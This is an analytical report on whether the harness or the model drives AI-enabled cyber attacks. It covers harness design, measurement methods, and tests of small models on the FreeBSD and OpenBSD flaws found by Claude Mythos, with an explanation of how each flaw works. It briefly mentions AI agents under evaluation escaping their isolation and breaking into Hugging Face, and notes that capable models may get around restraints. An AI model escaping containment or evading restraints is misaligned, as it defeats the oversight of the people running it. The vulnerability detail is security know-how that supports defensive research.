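# Harness or model: which matters more for AI-enabled cyber attacks, and how to weigh them

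## What a harness is and what is claimed for it

An AI system that attacks computers has two main parts. The language model is a neural network that reads and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. During 2026, security researchers, companies and government agencies came to disagree about which matters more for cyber risk. The answer affects policy because governments and developers can restrict who may use a few very capable models. Doing so can reduce the danger if it comes mostly from those models, but achieves much less if it comes mostly from the harness. A competent programmer can write a harness and put a cheaper model inside it.

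De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word "harness" from a horse's tack to the "test harness" that programmers use to run automatic checks on their code, and then to the "evaluation harness" that scores an AI system on a set of tasks. The harness in this dispute, which many papers call a scaffold, differs from an evaluation harness because it works during the task instead of grading the system from outside, and the model cannot act without it.

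### A model on its own

A model receives text, produces a continuation, and stops. It retains nothing from the exchange, so chat software must resend the whole conversation at every turn. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) concludes that a model by itself is not an agent, because it lacks a lasting loop of action, memory that carries over between calls, and tools. Given a page of source code, a good model can point to a line that looks wrong, but on its own it cannot open the next file, run the program, or check its guess.

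Developers train many models to refuse harmful requests, and providers run filters that block such requests. These safeguards are weakest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the provider's filters. O'Connor and Roccia point out in *Mythos*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, that anyone can also retrain such a model for attacks.

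### The loop

De Macedo defines a harness as software that runs a loop, gives the model tools, decides what text goes into the context window, and includes at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one such loop. The harness combines the instructions, the tool descriptions and the history so far into a text and sends it to the model. If the output contains a tool request, such as to read a file, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the history. The harness then condenses the history if it has grown too long, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a tool request.

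Suppose a researcher wants to find flaws in a small program that displays photographs. The harness copies the source code into a container, a sealed-off part of a computer, with no internet connection, and sends the model a single instruction to find a flaw that a malicious photo could trigger. The model first requests a list of the files, and the harness returns forty names. The model then requests the file that handles captions and finds a likely mistake. The program copies each caption into a space of 256 characters, and nothing in that file checks the length. The model writes a test photo with a caption of 10,000 characters. The harness opens the photo in the program, and nothing goes wrong, because a function in another file has already cut the caption short. Without that test, the researcher would have received a report of a flaw that does not exist.

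By now the history fills most of the context window, so the harness condenses it and saves a line to a notes file, "captions: tested, safe", which later runs can also use. The model moves on to the code that reserves memory for the picture. That code multiplies width by height, at one byte per pixel, and stores the product in a 32-bit number, which can be at most 4,294,967,295. For a picture 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high, the product is 4,295,032,832, so the stored number wraps round to 65,536. The program therefore reserves room for one row of pixels but tries to write all 65,537. The model writes a photo file that declares this size, the harness runs the program on it with a tool that watches memory, and the program crashes while writing past the reserved space.

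Meanwhile, other agents, each running the same model in its own loop, work through other files. One of them tries to download sample photos from the internet, but the harness's permission rules block the request. A fresh agent then receives only the crash report and the test photo, repeats the run on an untouched copy of the program, and confirms the flaw.

Real bug hunts look much like this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI developer Anthropic tested a new model that spring. It used an isolated container and a one-paragraph prompt, had the model rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, ran many agents in parallel on different files, and had a final agent check every report. Microsoft's harness, MDASH, is far more elaborate. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*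 (2026), it runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models. Some agents look for flaws, and others argue for and against each finding, which gains credibility if they cannot refute it. A last stage tries to build an input that triggers the flaw.

A harness's size is a poor guide to what it can do. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses for programming work. The smallest has about 100 lines, yet its reported scores on a standard programming benchmark fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. These scores come from different models and dates, however. According to the paper, the larger systems differ mainly in areas such as safety, error recovery, cost control and room for extensions.

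Some of that extra code consists of restraints. A restraint is any part of the harness or its surroundings that limits what the model can reach or do, such as the sealed container, the rule that blocked the download, a step at which a person must approve an action, or a monitor that records what the agent does. Whoever runs the harness chooses the restraints, whereas safeguards come from the model's developer or provider.

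### The stages of an attack

Finding the crashing photo is discovery, the first stage of an attack. The attacker must then turn the flaw into an exploit, an input that uses it to do something the system should not allow, such as running the attacker's commands when someone opens the picture. The next stage is entry, when an employee of the target company opens the picture and the attacker gains control of one machine. From there the attacker looks for passwords and moves through the network to other machines to reach a goal, such as copying the customer records or locking them for ransom. Many intruders skip the first two stages because they can get in with a stolen password or a publicly known flaw.

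How much a harness can help varies from stage to stage, so evidence about one stage may tell us little about another. In discovery, a test run gives a quick, clear result, and a thousand agents can work at once without harming each other. An agent inside a live network has to keep track of machines and passwords over a long period, and one clumsy step can alert the defenders. XBOW (2026), a company that sells automated attack tests, similarly concluded after trying Anthropic's model that auditing source code is mostly work for the "brain", while testing a live website also needs a "body". Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, divides even the work on source code into scanning, detection, checking, repair and exploit building, and argues that a better model helps with these to very different degrees.

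### The case for the harness

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at Harvard, argued in a June 2026 essay for a general audience that the harness is "just as important" as the model. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* appeared just after Anthropic released Claude Fable, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards. Schneier argued that better harnesses need neither massive data nor data centres. After Mythos showed what was possible, open-source developers tried to get similar results from other models, and he judged that they largely succeeded. He cited a Prague company that had reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable results with a much smaller model and a more sophisticated harness, and a group that had matched Fable with several cheaper models working together. On this view, a ban on one model achieves only a short delay.

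In a July interview, *Why an AI Harness May Matter More Than the Latest Model* (Schneier on Security), Schneier went further and said that models seem "largely interchangeable". He defines a harness broadly, as all the code between what a user types and what the user sees. That includes code that sends each task to a different model, so some of what he credits to the harness comes from combining models. One point in his June essay also fits badly with interchangeability. He wrote that Fable stood out less for its raw analytical power than for working without a sophisticated harness, and that difference is considerable for anyone who doesn't have one.

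The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, published an update on harnesses in July 2026. ASD (2026) stated that a well-engineered harness "can be as important a determinant of capability" as the model inside it, and that mid-tier models in a capable harness can match the results of top-tier ones. ASD was advising defenders, who by its account need not wait for access to the most advanced models, but it added that attackers can use the same harness. It cited results on benchmarks such as CyberGym as evidence. In CyberGym's default setting, which Microsoft used, the system receives the vulnerable source code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. This task belongs to the early part of an attack, so the results do not show that a harness matters as much inside a live network.

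The Bank of England made a similar claim on 2 September in *Frontier AI* (2026), an article summarising discussions in an information-sharing forum. It wrote that the benefits of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, "may depend as much on harness design" as on the model. The Bank said expressly that the article was neither policy nor guidance. The article contains no measurements, and its subject is defence. A bank that scans its own software has to sort real findings from false alarms, pass them to the right engineers and repair the code, and much of what the article presents as valuable in a harness helps with these tasks. An attacker may need only one flaw that works, so harness design could matter less to an attacker than to a bank.

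ASD and the Bank of England both say the harness may matter as much as the model. The stronger claim, that it dominates, comes mainly from companies. Microsoft summed up its experience with MDASH by saying, "The harness does the work, and the model is one input."

### The case for the model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described "a leap in these cyber skills". The company gave access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before models of similar ability spread. The main reason for crediting the model comes from the technical account by Carlini and colleagues. They used the same simple harness as in their earlier bug hunts and repeated an experiment in which a model had to write exploits for known flaws in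 Firefox. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. A month later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, called this ability a "step-change".

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that runs its own tests, was more measured. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* summarizes the institute's finding as "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving fast. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the institute also said in May that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model, and pointed to additional computing power. The amount of computation a user pays for in each attempt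 is therefore another factor, besides the model and the harness.

O'Connor and Roccia offer a way to reconcile the two camps. They argue that all the things people feared from Mythos were already possible with an older model, a good harness and some extra rounds of work: "What changed is how little engineering it now takes to do them." They had not used Mythos themselves, so they base this claim on public reports and their trials of Fable. Even if they are right, the change is serious, because a lack of engineering skill used to keep many would-be attackers from building a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

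### Who gains from each answer

Much of this evidence comes from firms with something to sell. Microsoft was offering MDASH to selected customers when it said the lasting advantage was in the system around the model. Fort wrote on the website of AISLE, a company that runs such a system, that the "moat", the advantage rivals cannot easily copy, is "the system, not the model". Zafar (2026) says much the same for the security firm Hadrian in *Forget the Frontier Model*. On the other side, Anthropic's announcement priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $125 per million written. A reputation for unmatched danger can help sell a model because it implies unmatched skill. Schneier called the announcement "obviously self-serving". ASD thanked Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Cisco for their advice on its update.

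Some of these companies have an interest in both models and harnesses, however. Anthropic also makes Claude Code, a widely used harness, and Microsoft has since put its own security model inside MDASH, according to *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*. XBOW sells the "body", yet it called Mythos Preview "a major advance" and substantially better than earlier models at finding possible flaws. That statement deserves some extra weight because it runs against XBOW's own interest.

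### Two meanings of "strong"

A "strong" harness may be one that is good at attacking, because it gives the model the right tools, keeps useful notes, divides the work well and tests each finding. It may also be one that is good at restraining the model, with tight permissions, real isolation and a human who approves risky steps. De Macedo's example of the horse shows how one word came to cover both, since the tack that ties the horse to the cart also stops it from bolting.

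Official advice covers both senses of "harness", as a source of capability and as a means of restraint. ASD's update on harnesses deals with what they add to a model's ability, while its separate advice of 24 July on AI agents (ASD, 2026) recommends minimal permissions, human approval for high-impact actions and constant monitoring. The Bank of England's article treats the harness as both a source of useful results and a place to install controls. In *Agent harness engineering*, written for the software company Red Hat, Shaket (2026) argues that capabilities are moving into the model, while permissions and isolation have to stay outside it. If that is right, as models improve, the harness will matter less for carrying out attacks and more for restraining the model.

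A harness can be strong in both senses at once. The container in the invented bug hunt let the agents crash the program any number of times, which helped the search, and it also kept them off the internet.

According to the slogan, a weak harness lets a modest model do serious damage, while a strong one constrains a powerful model. This is largely true if "strong" means good at restraining, but false if it means good at attacking, because a modest model achieves less in a poor attack harness and a powerful model achieves more in a good one. Even in the restraining sense, loose permissions only let a modest model do harm it is already able to do, such as deleting a company's files. They do not help it find a flaw it would otherwise miss. Restraints are also software, which a capable model may get around, as AI agents under evaluation did in July 2026 when they escaped their isolation and broke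 into the AI platform Hugging Face. And the slogan applies only to people who want their agents restrained. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model and writes an attack harness for it can leave the restraints out.

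## How to compare the effect of a harness with the effect of a model

To find out whether a harness adds more to an attack than a model does, a tester has to change one of them and keep everything else the same. S(m, h, b, t) is the probability that model m, running in harness h with token budget b, succeeds at task t. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt, and it represents the third factor, computation.

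The model effect is the change in S when m changes and h, b and t stay the same. The harness effect is the change in S when only h changes. The interaction is the difference between what a harness change does for one model and what it does for another:

[S(m₂, h₂) − S(m₂, h₁)] − [S(m₁, h₂) − S(m₁, h₁)], with b and t fixed.

If h₂ is the better harness and m₂ the better model, a positive interaction means the better model gains more from the better harness than the weaker model does.

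A new harness often changes the budget too. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) points out that extra guidance, more spending on model calls, limits on execution and chances to repair mistakes can all change an agent's success. A harness that lets the model try ten times changes both the harness (h) and the budget (b), and a tester who ignores this will credit the harness with gains that came from the extra spending.

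Chance also complicates the comparison, because S is a probability and a single run only estimates it. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three programming harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Some differences were too large to attribute to chance. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model, but 14 points above one of them with a different model on another set of tasks. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style workflows in several languages, shows more directly that a harness's effect depends on the model. Across the same four harnesses, Claude Opus 4.8's scores varied by 22.5 points and GLM-5.1's by less than one.

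### An invented example

Suppose a tester has two models each try to exploit the same 100 known flaws, once in a plain harness and once in an elaborate one, with equal token budgets. The numbers are invented.

| | Plain harness | Elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 30% |
| Newer model | 40% | 90% |

To separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, a comparison needs at least two models, each tested with the same two harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends this two-by-two grid as the minimum.

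Success rises by 80 points from the worst model-harness pair to the best. If the tester changes the model first, the model adds 30 points and the harness then adds 50, so the harness looks more important. If the tester changes the harness first, it adds 20 points and the model then adds 60, so the model looks three times as important. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because each counts the entire 30-point interaction as part of the effect of whichever factor changes second.

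The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, removes the dependence on order by averaging each contributor's gain over all the orders. The model gets (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 points and the harness gets (20 + 50) / 2 = 35. According to *Compositional RL* (2026), the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors receive equal credit, a contributor that never changes anything receives none, and a contributor's share in a combination of two problems is the sum of its shares in each.

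No attacker in the example gains the average of 35 points from the elaborate harness. An attacker with the older model gains 20, and one with the newer model gains 50. The effect of a change depends on what people already have, and the average discards that information. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) reports a real case from web-search agents, in which researchers swapped a trained model into four roles, singly and together. For one model, swapping the reasoning role alone added 0.1 points, yet that role's Shapley value was 10.3, almost all of it from combinations with other roles. Anyone who upgraded only that role because of its high Shapley value would have gained almost nothing.

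### Three traps

A factor appears to matter more when the comparison covers a wider range of it. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks and found that the variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models. Because variance is a squared quantity, the spread was about 2.8 times as wide. They chose models that were close together on a leaderboard, but their harnesses ranged from a bare minimum to one with retries, self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with a wider range of models. It tested eight, from the very small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, each in two working harnesses. Across 54 benchmarks, the range of the model effects was 5.2 times that of the harness effects.

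These results are compatible. The first is more relevant to someone choosing among closely matched models, and the second to a government asking whether a frontier model is more dangerous than a small one.

A harness looks most effective when it is compared with no harness at all. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of harness design, lists a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, that solves 5.6 per cent of a set of web tasks on its own and 48.5 per cent in a harness. That 42.9-point gap is a poor guide to how much one harness improves on another, which is the relevant comparison for attackers who can already download a decent one.

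Scores near 0 or 100 per cent cause a different problem, because they leave little room for a difference to show. If a model already solves 99 tasks out of 100, a better harness can add at most one point. If every task is too hard for both models, the scores will show no difference between harnesses. Scores near the ends are easier to compare as log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.41, while a rise from 90 to 99 per cent adds 2.40, because failures fall to a tenth. At exactly 0 or 100 per cent the log-odds are infinite, and only easier or harder tasks will help.

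The measured effect of a harness also depends on whether the score gives partial credit. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses and found that stronger models varied less between harnesses in average score, which includes partial credit. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a standard deviation of 1.9 points in average score, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9.1 points. For attacks, the share of tasks completed is usually the more relevant measure, because an incomplete exploit doesn't give the attacker access.

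The last trap is a harness that makes the decisions the test is meant to measure. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited a published test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Two frontier models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, and the scoring program checked only the form of the answer, not whether the records were correct. The researchers then handed those decisions to the models and compared the records with the truth. Neither change was enough alone, but with both, eight models that had looked alike ranged from 0.974 to zero.

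The same thing can happen in a bug hunt if the harness points the model to the faulty function or includes a test written for that flaw. This is a reason for caution about a 2026 experiment with agents of only 1.2 billion parameters. Human knowledge in a harness is legitimate when it applies broadly. A routine that tries oversized inputs on any program can find flaws in other software, unlike a hint about line 212 of one file. Evaluators can check for this by testing whether the harness still helps on software its builders have never seen.

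### A real example from software engineering

A survey by Guo and colleagues collected published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that an agent must fix. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, success ranged from 33.6 per cent in one harness to 53.6 per cent in another. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, which share a row in the survey, it ranged from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent across openly available harnesses. The narrower range does not by itself show that harnesses matter less as models improve. The log-odds below are calculated from the survey's percentages.

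| Comparison | Scores (%) | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lowest to highest harness | 33.6 to 53.6 | 20.0 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without the lowest entry | 49.0 to 53.6 | 4.6 | 0.18 |
| Opus 4 and 4.5 together, lowest to highest | 73.2 to 77.6 | 4.4 | 0.24 |
| Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 in the same harness | 67.6 to 74.4 | 6.8 | 0.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 in the same harness | 49.0 to 73.2 | 24.2 | 1.04 |

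The spread for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 4.5 times the spread for the Opus models in percentage points and 3.5 times in log-odds. The limited room for improvement near the top of the scale therefore explains only part of why the spread is smaller for the Opus models.

The Opus row has a more serious defect because it mixes two models, with the 73.2 from Opus 4 and the 77.6 from Opus 4.5. In mini-SWE-agent, which both models used, Opus 4.5 scored 6.8 points higher. That model effect is larger than the row's whole 4.4-point spread, so the spread can't be read as a harness effect. When the model is held fixed, the gap between harnesses varies. Opus 4 scored 67.6 per cent in mini-SWE-agent and 73.2 in a different harness, a gap of 5.6 points. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 and 77.6 in two open harnesses, but 80.9 in the one its developer used. Budget also affects the score, since the 76.8 came from a run with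 extended reasoning, and the same model and harness scored 74.4 with a medium setting.

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet row may have a similar problem. Its lowest entry is dated June 2024, but the survey notes that entries that specify a model version refer to the one from October. Without the June entry, the spread shrinks to 4.6 points and is slightly smaller than the Opus spread in log-odds. The survey warns that its table is not a controlled experiment, and these figures are too weak to show that harnesses matter less as models improve. The large gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 is better evidence for a model effect because both ran in the same type of harness, although the settings may have differed here too.

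### Four meanings of "matters more"

People who disagree about whether the harness or the model matters more may be answering different questions. Researchers usually want to know which explains more of the variation in scores. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. It compared each model's average score across the harnesses with the overall average, and did the same for each harness. Interaction was the variation between model-harness pairs that these averages couldn't explain. The model accounted for 58 per cent of the variance, the harness for 12, the interaction for 12 and differences between repeated runs for 18. On tasks that required finding facts in long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40 per cent. Such shares depend on the models, harnesses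 and tasks tested, so adding one very weak model would change them.

There is a strong case that improving a harness costs less than improving a model. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding one check before an agent submitted its work raised the pass rate on programming tasks by over 2 per cent. It also puts the cost of an earlier method for generating a harness automatically at about $500, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. But an attacker who rents a model doesn't pay to train it, and may be able to switch to a better one by changing a line in a settings file. Improvements to a harness can also become less useful as models improve. *Cochise* (2026), a harness for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a network), notes that researchers in that field have gradually replaced complex harnesses with simpler ones around more capable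 models.

How fast an improvement spreads is a separate matter. Anyone can copy a published harness or an open-weight model within minutes, and its developer can't recall it. A closed model stays on its provider's computers, so the provider controls who can use it, though it may sell access widely on the day of release. A harness that spreads quickly doesn't necessarily improve quickly. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one harness, tested with a fixed model, brought no significant gain in score but nearly doubled token use.

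Defenders and governments benefit most from knowing which factor they can act on. Limits on access to closed models and restraints in a company's own harness are both feasible, but neither affects a criminal who has downloaded a model and a harness. A factor that explains little of the variation may therefore still be the right one to regulate, if nobody can control the factor that explains most of it.

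### From test scores to harm

All of these comparisons concern success on tests. To connect it with damage, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method that borrows from older risk-assessment fields such as nuclear power. For a given type of attack:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

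The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of each step's probability of success, given that the earlier steps worked. The method first estimates every quantity for attackers without AI. Experts then estimate a range for how much an AI system with a given benchmark score would raise each quantity, and a simulation combines the ranges.

Because these quantities multiply, a large gain on a test can mean little for the expected damage. If a step already succeeds 90 per cent of the time, making it perfect raises the expected damage by at most a ninth. That improvement can look enormous in log-odds, so log-odds are useful for comparing test results but not for estimating harm. If a step succeeds 5 per cent of the time, raising it to 10 per cent doubles the expected damage, provided the other quantities stay the same.

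A model or harness can also change the number of attackers and attempts, which a success rate doesn't measure. Suppose the success rates in the invented table apply to 100 unskilled attackers who can operate only the plain harness and 5 skilled attackers who have the elaborate one. Each makes one attempt, and exploiting the flaw is the only step. With the older model, they can expect 100 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.30 = 11.5 successes. Giving everyone the newer model raises this to 44.5. If everyone instead keeps the older model but somebody publishes an easy-to-use version of the elaborate harness, the total is 31.5. The newer model does more harm here because so many of the attackers can't use a complicated harness. O'Connor and Roccia had this situation in mind when they said that Mythos reduced the engineering an attack requires.

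Now suppose the easy harness comes out first. The newer model then raises the number of successes from 31.5 to 94.5, an increase of 63 instead of 33. So the harm from releasing a model depends on which harnesses are already in circulation, and the harm from releasing a harness likewise depends on which models are available.

The estimates for real attacks are much rougher. Murray and colleagues acknowledge having little data on damage directly linked to AI, so their method relies heavily on expert judgement. The quantities also affect one another. Attackers will try more often if an attack becomes profitable, and companies will spend more on defence if their losses grow.

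## Smaller models tested on vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos found

Within days of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, the security company AISLE gave much smaller models two of the published vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. AISLE's chief scientist, Fort, wanted to see how much of the analysis these models could repeat. Sceptics have cited the results widely, often to support stronger claims than Fort made.

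### AISLE's test

Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, in a function that checks the credentials of computers requesting shared files. The function reserves 128 bytes of memory, writes a 32-byte header there, and then copies the credentials from the incoming message into the remaining 96 bytes without checking that they fit. The credentials can be up to 400 bytes long, so they can overrun the reserved space by up to 304 bytes. The FreeBSD developer markj (2026) wrote in *rpcsec_gss*, the note accompanying the official fix, that an attacker could use this to run code on the machine without logging in.

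Fort cut the function out of its file and sent it to eight models, most of them open-weight. He told them in the prompt that the function handles credentials from the network and that the credentials' length comes from the incoming message. Each model answered once, without tools or access to the surrounding code. All eight found the overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

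Fort also asked the models how an attacker might exploit the flaw, and told them which of FreeBSD's usual defences would not block the attack. All the models he graded chose a suitable technique. He then gave them a problem that Mythos Preview had faced: its attack code took more than 1,000 bytes, and only about 304 would fit. Mythos Preview had sent the code in pieces over 15 requests. None of the smaller models proposed this, though several suggested other ways to work within the limit. Fort did not test these suggestions, so they are much weaker evidence than working exploits, such as the one Mythos Preview wrote here or the 181 it wrote for Firefox.

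The other discovery, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, is much harder to see. When a computer sends data, it numbers the bytes, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. As Carlini and colleagues explain, OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It deletes a gap when a report covers it, and adds a gap to the end of the list when a report reveals a new one. If one report deleted the only gap and added a new one, the system would write to an invalid memory address and crash. This should be impossible, because the reported range would have to start both below the gap and above everything received so far.

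A range can seem to start both below the gap and above the highest received byte because the byte numbers wrap round. OpenBSD compared two numbers by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign, which gives the wrong answer when they are very far apart. With 8-bit numbers, for example, a difference of 128 or more counts as negative. If the gap starts at 10 and the highest received byte is 20, a range that claims to start at 140 is 130 above the start of the gap, which counts as below it, and 120 above the highest received byte, which counts as above it. The actual numbers have 32 bits, and an attacker could choose such a start because OpenBSD checked where the range ended but not where it began.

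The eight models' results varied widely on this flaw. GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, worked out the whole chain and proposed essentially OpenBSD's own fix. Fort gave it an A+. Kimi K2 got an A− for part of the chain, and the other six ranged from B+ down to F. Qwen3 32B had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but described this code as "robust". The prompt also contained a strong hint. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by an author with a background in penetration testing, points out that the prompt told the models to consider how the comparisons behave when the numbers wrap round.

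Fort added a third task, a short Java program that looks vulnerable to a common database attack but is safe because it discards the user's input before it reaches the database. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 recognized that the program was safe, and many larger models did not. Fort described the results as close to inverse scaling, meaning that smaller models did better. But in his full results, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were right in all three trials, Claude Opus 4.6 was also right, and GPT-OSS-120b, which had done very well on the OpenBSD test, was wrong. These results better support his other claim, that no model is best at every security task.

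### False alarms on repaired code

Soon after Fort published, a reader fed the repaired FreeBSD function to GPT-OSS-20b, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the faulty and the repaired code. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs. The most common false claim was that a negative length could get past the new check, although FreeBSD stores the length as a number that cannot be negative.

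This makes the original eight out of eight much less impressive, since a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have matched it. Suppose a codebase has 1,000 functions, one of which is flawed. A scanner that always catches flawed code but also flags two thirds of sound code would flag the flawed function along with 666 others. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower than on the repaired function, which closely resembles the faulty one. GPT-OSS-120b raised no false alarms, but it was run only three times. A model with a 60 per cent false-alarm rate would have about a one in sixteen chance of raising none in three runs.

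Fort took the false alarms as support for his thesis, because they show why a model needs a system around it to catch its errors. That inference is reasonable, but the models had no such system when they answered, so the test had not yet measured its effect.

### Who finds the function?

Fort acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan, and that they did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish. His critics considered that limit decisive. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter compared the test to looking for a needle in two pieces of straw instead of a haystack. Fort replied that a well-designed harness isolates the relevant code, as both AISLE's and Anthropic's do.

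On 17 April Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, published a direct test of the objection, *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Semgrep ran five models eight times each on the whole file that contained each flaw, and then on the function alone, without Fort's hints. Given the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 identified the right function and part of the mechanism in two runs. Opus 4.6 never did, although in seven runs it reached the right function after first reporting something else. Given only the function, both models explained part of the mechanism in all eight runs. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in every whole-file run, but found at least two of its three ingredients every time it saw the function alone.

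Naming the right function is trivial when a model is given only one, so whether it identifies the mechanism of the vulnerability is a fairer measure. Semgrep did not report any runs on repaired code, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Still, the critics were right that isolating the function makes a large difference.

This is easy to automate, however. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used opencode, a free coding agent, and had the model under test split each file into chunks. A separate agent then searched each chunk and could look up other files. The faulty FreeBSD function was chunk 30 of 42. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the flaw in three runs out of three. Vidoc, which also sells a security product, chose the file but did not point the models to the function.

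On the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 again succeeded in all three of Vidoc's runs, and GPT-5.4 failed in all three. The benefit of chunking seems to depend on the model. Opus 4.6 had no successes in Semgrep's whole-file runs but three out of three with chunking, while GPT-5.4 did not improve. The two companies used different prompts and scoring, so this comparison is only suggestive. Within Vidoc's test, both models used the same harness, so the whole difference on OpenBSD came from the model.

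### Scanning a whole kernel

When a harness splits a file, someone still has to choose the file. Fort, in *System Over Model*, avoided that choice by scanning every file. His scanner, nano-analyzer, is a single program of about 1,700 lines. It prompts a model to write a short security briefing on a file, look for flaws in it, and then review each finding over several rounds. During the review, the model can search the rest of the codebase for a word or name. The scanner never runs the code it examines.

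Fort first tried it on the 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw. He had also tested three of the models on both versions of the isolated function, so the results can be compared. The table shows the number of alarms in three runs.

| Model | Function alone, faulty | Function alone, repaired | Whole file in scanner, faulty | Whole file in scanner, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
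| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Without the scanner, GPT-OSS-20b raised an alarm every time, so its alarms carried no information. With the scanner, it could tell the vulnerable code from the repaired code. GPT-OSS-120b had no room to improve, and Qwen3 32B seems to have got worse. Three runs are too few to be sure of any of this. The scanner test was also harder in that it required reading a whole file, but its standard for repaired code was easier because Fort counted only alarms about this particular flaw.

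He then scanned the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has roughly 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The scan took ten hours with gpt-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings survived the scanner's own review. Fort checked the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, with the help of other coding assistants, and several were real. The maintainer of FreeBSD's file-sharing code confirmed one, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old, whose severity was still undecided. The model fees for this scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the preliminary tests came to less than $100, not counting the reviewers' time.

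This is much better evidence than the original test. Nobody had reported these bugs before, so nobody could have built the answers into the harness. The number of false alarms a reviewer has to read to reach a real flaw still matters, and an independent repeat of the experiment gives a better estimate of it.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, security researcher clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files, including the one with the FreeBSD flaw. In the first run, neither of two open-weight models reported it. Gemma 4 31B cited a length check that the code does not contain. GPT-OSS-20b described the flaw correctly but judged it valid in only one of three review rounds, so the scanner dropped it. That run understated what both models could do. When clearbluejar repeated the steps that had failed, Gemma caught the flaw in all 17 repeats, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived in 11 of 14.

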